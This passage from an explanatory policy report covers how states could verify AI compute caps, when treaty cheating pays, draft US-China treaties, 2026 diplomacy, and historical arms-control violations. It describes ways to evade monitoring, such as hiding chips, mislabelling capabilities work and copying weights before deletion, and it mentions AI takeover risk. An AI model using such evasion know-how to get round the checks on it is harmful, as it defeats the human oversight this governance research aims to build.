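Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out. The slow links could carry text answers but not gradients, the large sets of corrections that chips exchange during training. Minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

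This works much better with a high compute cap than with a low one. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would need over 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24.

Chips could also log their own work. Many already have security features that control which software starts or protect data while the chip uses it, and designers could extend these to make the log trustworthy. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But each side would have to trust chips that the other's suppliers may have designed, and existing chips may not be secure enough.

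A compromise is to attach a separate secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it talks to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Auditing a company's compute

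To check its own companies, a government can start with their records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would verify these reports and check for hidden compute. Lifland argues that delaying only training runs lets better algorithms accumulate unused, and that these could later produce a burst of progress or be stolen by a rival.

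*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for this. Companies log each workload's chip-hours, who ran it, when, and on what chips. Depending on the type of work, they also log the model, code, data or transcript. AI classifiers and staff then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "everything else" category.

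In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and customers get 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

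Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. An error of that size may be tolerable in a slowdown but is too large for a ceiling, because 6% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten months.

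They worry most about capabilities work labeled as something else and about compute outside the company's own accounts. To discourage false reports, they would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with real liability.

### What could start now

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Main cost |
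|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, interviews | Usable now | Access to buildings and staff |
| Audited company logs | Could start soon, but weak without stronger auditing | Logging systems and auditors |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Small changes to existing equipment | No large training runs on those chips |
| Power meters | Tested in simulation and on GPU current | Meters and a supervised reference recording |
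| Network taps and re-running | Pilot on one rack | New taps and a secure cluster |
| Processors added to chips | Under two years of development, by a 2024 estimate | A retrofit for every chip |
| Security features in new chips | Years away | Replacement of insecure chips |
| Shutdown | Usable now | Loss of the AI services the chips provide |

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to re-running. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for a secure cluster big enough to repeat 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip data center would cost about $30 million. Replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at that price would cost over $600 billion, which is a good reason to prefer equipment that fits existing chips. Newer chips would lower that figure, but it would still be large.

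Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools still aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

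A shutdown is the easiest state to check because idle chips use little power, but it also cuts off everyone who relies on AI. Better verification tools would let the data centers turn back on. A government that may want a ceiling in 2029 has good reason to fund pilots of these tools now, even if it has no plans for a treaty.

### Assurance and secrecy

Stronger evidence about what a data center is doing usually requires more intrusive inspection. A power meter reveals very little about a model, but it can detect only patterns in power use. Re-running a computation can confirm what a developer did, but someone has to load the weights, code and data into a machine that a rival helped to secure. The US has more to lose from this, because a leak of its best weights could wipe out a lead of several months. States have refused closer inspection before, and a dispute over on-site visits kept underground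 tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban.

Hashes solve part of the problem, because an inspector can hold them for years without learning what they represent. The difficulty comes when the operator has to open the underlying records for checking. One option is to do this in a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such trust is unnecessary, because each side could check the result on redundant hardware and only simple analog parts would need joint inspection. This is plausible in theory, but neither government is likely to risk its best model on it until hostile experts have spent a long time trying to break the system.

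*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that early research can reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries. Baker and colleagues would also limit checks to large-scale compute and require several parties to approve before anyone could use a monitoring device to switch chips off. These safeguards should satisfy many companies, which already let cloud providers run their models.

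Armed forces will be harder to persuade. Even a power trace might show when a military system is busy, and the declared work itself may be secret. But if a treaty exempts military data centers, each side has to assume the other could train a forbidden model in one.

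## International treaties and the incentive to comply

Better inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they don't give a government a reason to sign a treaty. A government will accept a ceiling if it expects to do better under one than in a race. It will then comply for as long as cheating seems likely to leave it worse off.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state is considering a covert program. Let $p$ be the probability that other states detect the program in time to stop it, $G$ the state's gain if they don't, and $L$ its loss if they do, with both measured relative to complying. Cheating pays when

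$$(1-p)G > pL$$

so the treaty deters the state only if

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a state would gain 10 units ($G$) by cheating secretly and lose 40 ($L$) by getting caught, the chance of detection ($p$) must be above 10/50, or 20%, to deter it. These numbers might fit a model slightly above the ceiling that gives its owner a commercial edge. But suppose the state's leaders believe that the first country with superhuman AI will permanently dominate all the others. If that raises $G$ to 360 while $L$ stays at 40, $p$ must be above 360/400, or 90%. Inspectors with an even chance of catching a covert program would deter the state in the first case but not in the second.

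Heavier penalties could make up for weak inspections, but only up to a point. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty $L$ has to exceed $G$, so in the second case it would have to rise from 40 to more than 360. It is hard to threaten a nuclear power credibly with a loss that large. Governments that would rather comply may also start a covert program if they believe that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage and that a rival may already have a program of its own.

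Fear of losing control of the AI works in the other direction. Suppose that winning the race is worth 400 to a state, that losing control of its AI would cost it 4,000, and that it puts the probability of losing control at $q$. Then

$$G = 400(1-q) - 4{,}000q$$

If $q$ is 1%, $G$ is 356 and the treaty needs about a 90% chance of detection. If $q$ is 9%, $G$ falls to 4 and a 10% chance is enough. If $q$ is 10%, a government should expect to lose by cheating even if there are no inspectors. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory for roughly this reason. But a government that puts the risk at 1% would still see an incentive to cheat, and inspections must be good enough to deter the less worried government. Convincing evidence about the risk could therefore help a treaty as much as better monitoring.

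$L$ also depends on how long the state expects the treaty to last. If membership is worth 4 units a year and the state expects the treaty to last ten more years, it loses 40 units if expelled. If it expects the treaty to collapse in two years, it loses only 8, and the detection probability needed to deter a violation that gains it 10 units rises from 20% to 56%, so doubts about a treaty's future can contribute to its collapse.

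### What inspections give away

If $p$ is too low, the natural remedy is more inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse it. A deal has to be transparent enough to reassure the monitoring state without endangering the state being inspected. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

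In their model, one state can secretly arm, and the other offers it a better settlement in return for not doing so. A deal that relies only on spying and satellites can hold if and only if

$$\delta\left[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\right]S \ge -k + \delta\lambda\left[W - V\right]$$

Here $k$ is the cost of trying to arm for one period, $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. $S$ is the value the deal creates by avoiding a war or an arms race, and $\delta$ is the weight the states give to the next period. $W$ is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, and $V$ is what it would get if the deal broke down. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

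Inspections help by raising $\tau$, but they can also weaken the inspected state in any later conflict, which tempts the other side to break the deal and exploit the advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

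For a capability ceiling, this trade-off is likely to be worst at military data centers. AI may also be a harder case than the model allows for, because the model assumes that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming, and that the other side can then withdraw the reward. If superhuman AI made its owner too powerful to punish, the threat to withdraw the reward would no longer work, and the treaty would depend entirely on detecting the program before it succeeded.

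### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which MIRI published in November 2025, is meant to give two hostile governments enough confidence to stop. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, oversees the treaty by consensus. A technical body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the FLOP limits. In an emergency, its director can change those limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

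Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and put it in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Countries update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Countries outside the treaty are not allowed to have large AI clusters, which gives them a strong reason to join. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues point to its existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

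If someone has credible evidence of a hidden site, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to the technical body's data. A veto would look suspicious, but as Iraq showed, a state may refuse inspectors for reasons other than hiding a violation.

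Under the draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Since these steps also need consensus, they would work against a smaller country but not against China or the United States. Those two can effectively penalize each other only by acting alone. The draft allows any member with credible evidence of a violation to act, starting with trade restrictions and visa bans and ending, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

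Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, and they sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their major AI systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
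3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full treaty takes effect, and other countries join.
5. The world works on alignment and on the other problems that superintelligence would cause.
6. Once it has solved them, it builds superintelligence safely.

This order makes sense because both governments can learn how much their inspectors can detect before their security depends on it.

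### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 under which they jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centers both sides can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, the plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, including by hiding some of its chips.

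The two governments begin raising the shared ceiling in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them worldwide, but they must publish their research so that dozens of companies in several countries can reach the frontier. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s. Huge numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts then work on alignment inside guarded data centers, whose connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

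A rising ceiling makes compliance more attractive because members get better AI every year and so lose more if they are expelled. It also reduces $G$, because a covert program has to outdo increasingly capable legal AI before it offers much of an advantage. Scher and colleagues' low ceiling offers neither benefit. But Plan A lets the whole world get much closer to superintelligence, so a country that broke the deal in the 2030s would have less work left to reach it. Open research would also help cheats as well as honest developers.

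### How long a deal can last

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date, and they want the world to be ready to wait for decades. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Because a country determined to race might refuse, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as off switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centers to third countries.

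Plan A proposes finishing within a decade or two of signing. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons: arms control deals tend to break down, hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and training gets cheaper. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. In the scenario, humanity trusts its AIs enough to begin handing over some powers in about 2040.

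Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, whereas governments can always end a long pause early. That seems right, but it assumes that governments can keep a long treaty in force.

Much of the disagreement is over whether AI at about human level can safely do alignment research. If it can, ten years with vast numbers of expert AIs might achieve more than several decades of human work. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first such systems would be trustworthy or good enough at the work, and consider building them a gamble.

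### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that rivals would agree to such a treaty. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to upset the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, and that this conflict makes meaningful arms control impossible. The argument concerns nuclear weapons, but it would also apply to AI if either side saw the technology mainly as a way to win. Perry World House argues more modestly in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that enforcement hardly matters until both sides are open to a deal.

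Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty argues that support for a policy often appears suddenly, and that an alarming near miss could change minds quickly. This is a good reason to have a draft ready, but it doesn't show that the near miss will come before a model that nobody can contain.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more specific objection to Plan A, which is that the plan covers compute monitoring at length but includes almost nothing about how the American and Chinese governments would settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that either country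 would put its economy at such risk without a better procedure for settling disputes.

One of the plan's authors answered that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even an unstructured deal would improve on the status quo. But a ceiling needs at least a default rule for when talks fail. Under Scher and colleagues' consensus rule, the existing limits stay in force, so neither country can loosen them alone. Either country can also block a permanent tightening, which could be dangerous if better algorithms made the old limits too generous.

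The critic also doubts that China would feel it needed a deal. The American lead in AI is perhaps eight months, and China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. Plan A's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more. If so, the best time for a deal is when neither government is confident of winning, and that period may be short.

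Privacy may be the most troubling issue for ordinary users. The critic says that Plan A's monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask an AI. Consumer services that firmly promise to keep no records could use only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while services without that promise could use up to 100 billion. The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work with far more private use. This concession doesn't explain who would hold governments to their promises. The United States and China would each have good reason to watch the other's training runs, but much less reason to protect the privacy of the other's citizens.

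### Diplomacy in December 2026

None of the international agreements or appeals of 2026 sets a capability ceiling. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

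The talks between the United States and China matter more for a ceiling, but they have produced little. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two countries had held their first AI dialogue by the time Xi visited the White House in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. By China's account, the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

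The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

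The dialogue and the incident channel resemble parts of Scher and colleagues' first two stages. The promise about military decisions limits how armed forces use AI, but both countries could keep it while building systems of any capability. The announcements from these summits did not commit either country to declare its data centers or give notice of large training runs. Each country would have to do both before the other could check whether it was complying with a ceiling.

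## How states kept and broke earlier limits on weapons

Nobody knows how likely inspectors would be to catch a covert AI program in time. The closest evidence comes from a century of limits on weapons. States that signed those agreements often had strong reasons to cheat, and some cheated for many years. How they cheated and how other states found out give a rough idea of what an AI treaty would face.

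### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and Germany paid their costs. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections over 39.5 months, or nearly 30 a day.

By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost six million rifles and 104,000 machine guns. But the army had demobilized and got rid of much of its equipment before inspectors arrived, so they never learned how many weapons it had started with and couldn't work out how many were missing. They resorted to paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they helped to find. Inspectors would have the same trouble counting missing AI chips if they didn't know how many there were to begin with.

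The more serious violations took place abroad, where the inspectors had no right to go. The German army worked on tanks at Kazan in the Soviet Union and trained about 120 fighter pilots at a Soviet airbase at Lipetsk. The arms maker Krupp set up a dummy company in the Netherlands to keep its submarine designers working. According to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), prototypes built in Spain and Finland became the models for later German U-boats.

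In late 1926, about six years after the secret rearmament began, German Social Democrats leaked Germany's collaboration with the Soviets to the *Manchester Guardian*. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors because they wanted better relations with Germany. Marshal Foch, the Allied officer in charge, announced that Germany had fully complied, a claim that Time's *Momentous Transition* called untrue. The inspectors' own report described hidden weapons, but it stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in 1933, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*.

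The illegal stocks were fairly small. In February 1927 the head of the German army told the cabinet that the army had about 350,000 hidden rifles and 675 guns, with enough ammunition for a single day of battle. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the Allies had largely succeeded in disarming Germany. But the secret work had preserved designs and trained people, which helped Germany rearm quickly once Hitler took power. Its aircraft industry made 30 planes a month in 1933 and 425 in 1936. Similarly, under a ceiling on AI that limited chips but not research, a country could keep improving its algorithms and then train a much better model as soon as it left the treaty.

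By 1933 Britain and France knew a great deal about Germany's rearmament. France sent Britain a dossier of violations in August, and the British War Office agreed with about 90% of it. But the Foreign Office wanted to save the Geneva disarmament talks, so it put off replying for months. In January 1934 it warned that taking the violations to the League of Nations would bring "a direct conflict between our two countries." France dropped the matter, and Hitler openly repudiated the treaty's military clauses in March 1935.

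One British excuse with some merit was that the evidence came from secret sources and so couldn't be used as public proof. The inspectors who might have supplied such proof had left in 1927. French intelligence counted Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers, which made the German army look far stronger than it was. That may have discouraged France from acting when German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936.

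Threats had worked better when the Allies agreed. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial center, and Germany sped up its disarmament. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923, in a dispute over reparations, German resistance stopped most inspections for almost two years.

Tanner notes that in 1923 the Allies switched their inspectors from majority to unanimous decisions, which gave British officers a veto and slowed the work considerably. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council order a challenge inspection. Majority voting would work better than unanimity against a cheating great power, though a great power might refuse to sign the treaty for the same reason.

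### Warships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited total battleship tonnage to 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*). It limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 added more rules. None of the three treaties created an inspectorate, so governments relied mainly on naval attachés, officers posted to embassies who reported on foreign fleets.

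Attachés could count battleships, which take years to build, but they couldn't judge a ship's displacement by sight. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, completed in December 1931, displaced 11,712 tons without fuel, 17% over the limit. In August 1936 an explosion on board forced it into a British dry dock at Gibraltar, where officials examined the ship and concluded it was too heavy. Britain made no formal complaint. Japan's *Mogami* class was probably the worst violation, according to Naval Gazing (2018).

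*Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study by Burns and Urquidi, concludes in its final volume that the signatories appear to have honored the naval treaties. That is too generous, but the known cheating mostly involved ships that exceeded the treaties' weight limits, not secret fleets.

Legal evasion probably did more damage than outright violations. Costlow describes how Japan and Britain put their effort into cruisers once the Washington Naval Treaty had limited battleships, and Japan came to lead the world in heavy cruiser design. The Versailles Treaty limited Germany's new armored ships to 10,000 tons but did not limit the size of their guns. Germany built "pocket battleships" with 11-inch guns, when the other naval powers' cruisers could carry only 8-inch ones. A cap on training compute would give AI companies the same incentive to put more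 effort into whatever it didn't count.

The lack of inspections also hurt a country that may have been innocent. The Washington treaty banned new fortifications on Japan's Pacific islands, but Japan didn't let foreign naval officers tour them, and American officials became convinced that it was fortifying them in secret. Japanese records examined after the war did not support this, but the suspicion had already made Americans less willing to trust Japan's promises. In 1936 the last naval conference failed to keep Japan in the system, and the *Los Angeles Times* expected a naval race to follow, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

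### Secret work in laboratories and factories

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then greatly expanded its own weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

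In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in effect for 14 years by then. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia allowed some visits to civilian sites but never opened its main military laboratories.

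As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which regularly checked that none was missing. In the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited, but in buildings their routine checks did not cover. The IAEA checked that the material Iraq declared was there (correctness, in the terms used for AI chips) but not that Iraq had declared everything (completeness).

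Iraq's nuclear weapons program stayed hidden for about ten years, until the country lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector described the program's enrichment equipment, and that June inspectors photographed trucks hauling some of it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. UN inspectors then carried out the disarmament themselves. Tanner notes that the Versailles inspectors had instead left the German government to destroy its own weapons. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

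Iran also hid nuclear work while belonging to the NPT. In August 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran acknowledged the following year that it had been working on enrichment centrifuges for 18 years. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second plant, built into a mountain at Fordow.

In a 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and to stockpile no more than 300 kg. Inspectors used cameras and electronic seals and had daily access to the main plants. The IAEA found that Iran kept to the main limits until after the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed them openly in 2019.

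These inspections worked well at the declared plants, but they did not establish what Iran had done elsewhere. In 2018 Israeli agents stole nuclear documents from Tehran that helped inspectors find traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, a day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

### Radars, missiles and test explosions

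The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide a nationwide defense. Around 1979, the Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to tear down the radar, which never went into service.

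The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it later said the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

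New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. These gave each side good evidence about the other's weapons but did not make either side want a new treaty. Costlow suggests that New START's limits on long-range weapons may have pushed Russia toward the shorter-range missiles that violated the INF Treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor.

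The 1963 test ban lasted longer, partly because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

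The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing there but carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. An AI treaty could have the same limited success if its compute cap were high enough to verify easily but too high to prevent dangerous systems.

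### Comparing the cases

The years in this table run from roughly when the violation began, or when the treaty took effect if that was later, to when the violation was clearly exposed.

| Limit | Main check | Known violation | What exposed it | Years | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty | Inspections anywhere in Germany | Hidden arms, weapons work abroad | Press leak | About 6 | Inspectors withdrawn |
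| Naval treaties | Attachés | Overweight cruisers | Repairs in a foreign dock (*Gorizia*) | About 5 | No formal complaint |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Very large weapons program | Defector | 14 | Private pressure, some visits |
| NPT, Iraq | Inspections of declared material | Secret enrichment | Inspections after a lost war, defector | About 10 | Forced disarmament |
| NPT, Iran | Inspections of declared material | Secret enrichment | Exile group | About 17 | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
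| ABM Treaty | Satellites | One large radar | Satellites | About 4 | Radar torn down |
| INF Treaty | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | One type of missile | US intelligence | About 6 | US withdrawal |
| 1963 test ban | Remote sensors | No secret test proved | None | None | None |

Large objects were much easier to find than activities inside ordinary buildings. Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was under construction, but the Soviet biological program and Iraq's enrichment work stayed hidden for a decade or more. In Iran, outsiders exposed the big plant at Natanz within a few years after construction began, although the research behind it had gone on since the 1980s.

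Routine inspectors were good at confirming what a country had declared, but they exposed few of the major violations by themselves. Defectors, exiles, spies and satellites revealed many of the others. Inspections may still have helped by forcing cheats to use more expensive or awkward methods. Germany, for example, might not have trained its pilots in the Soviet Union if it could have trained them openly at home.

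The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found no meaningful link between inspection and compliance in the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. It argued that compliance depended on whether a country had negotiated the limits or had them imposed on it. But the victors demanded the most inspections from a defeated country they already distrusted, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether inspections work. The Soviet Union later broke two treaties it had freely negotiated, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty.

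These cases can't show how often cheating gets caught, because nobody knows how much went undetected. The discovery times in the table are probably too short, because it leaves out programs that were never found. Even an apparent detection can be doubtful. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, and experts still disagree about whether it was a secret nuclear test.

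Some treaties may also have held because nobody badly wanted to break them. Costlow argues that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made. Britain, Japan and the US Congress all wanted to spend less on battleships in 1921, so they were fairly willing to accept the limits in the Washington treaty. A ceiling on AI would require the leading countries to give up something they are spending enormous sums to get.

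### Where AI training fits

Whether an AI violation would be as visible as the Krasnoyarsk radar or as easy to hide as a Soviet laboratory depends largely on the compute cap. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in ten months takes about 100,000 H100s, which need a large building and roughly as much electricity as a small city. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes only 16 H100s, which would fit in a closet, if the violator can wait five years. Satellites and power records might reveal the first project but would be almost useless for detecting the second.

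A large data center is still harder to judge than the radar was, because it looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing. The radar's location and direction violated the ABM Treaty, and anyone with a good satellite could see both.

Slow detection is a more serious problem. Even the Krasnoyarsk radar stayed hidden for about four years. A covert program with 100,000 H100s that stayed hidden that long could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP with more than three years left over. Inspectors would therefore have to find a large AI project much faster than anyone found the secret programs in the table.

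The comparison with these weapons is also too optimistic because AI differs from them. Inspectors who watched a missile being cut up knew it was gone, but someone can copy a model's weights before deleting them in front of an inspector, and the copy will work just as well. The nearest historical parallel is the knowledge that German engineers kept after their weapons had been destroyed.

Commercial use also makes a ban harder. Governments could ban intermediate-range missiles outright because no business needed them, but many businesses need AI chips. The Versailles inspectors faced a milder version of this problem. They inspected nearly 7,000 German factories and cleared 6,920 for civilian work, but the British general who led the arms inspections would not promise that Germany couldn't convert them back in wartime. Converting a factory would at least have required new tools, whereas a data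 center can switch from serving customers to training by running different software.

Progress in AI is also much faster than it was in shipbuilding. The Washington treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider whether new technology required changes. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a compute cap left unchanged for eight years would then allow training equivalent to 6,561 times the original limit.

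Most past arms limits could survive some cheating. The NPT did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but many people still consider it a success because the number of nuclear states stayed low. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, in which case one successful violation would be too many.

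Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on parity, since each side could destroy the other even if one gained a small advantage. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept limits. Daley therefore considers a more modest deal, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without capping them. This would be easier to accept because neither country would have to stop, but each would only learn that the other was approaching a dangerous level.

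AI might improve inspections by finding suspicious patterns in chip records that human analysts would miss. But Daley warns that the same tools would let inspectors infer more secrets from the records they receive. A country that agreed to share its data-center logs one year might therefore refuse the next, even if it had nothing illegal to hide.

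## Secret state programs

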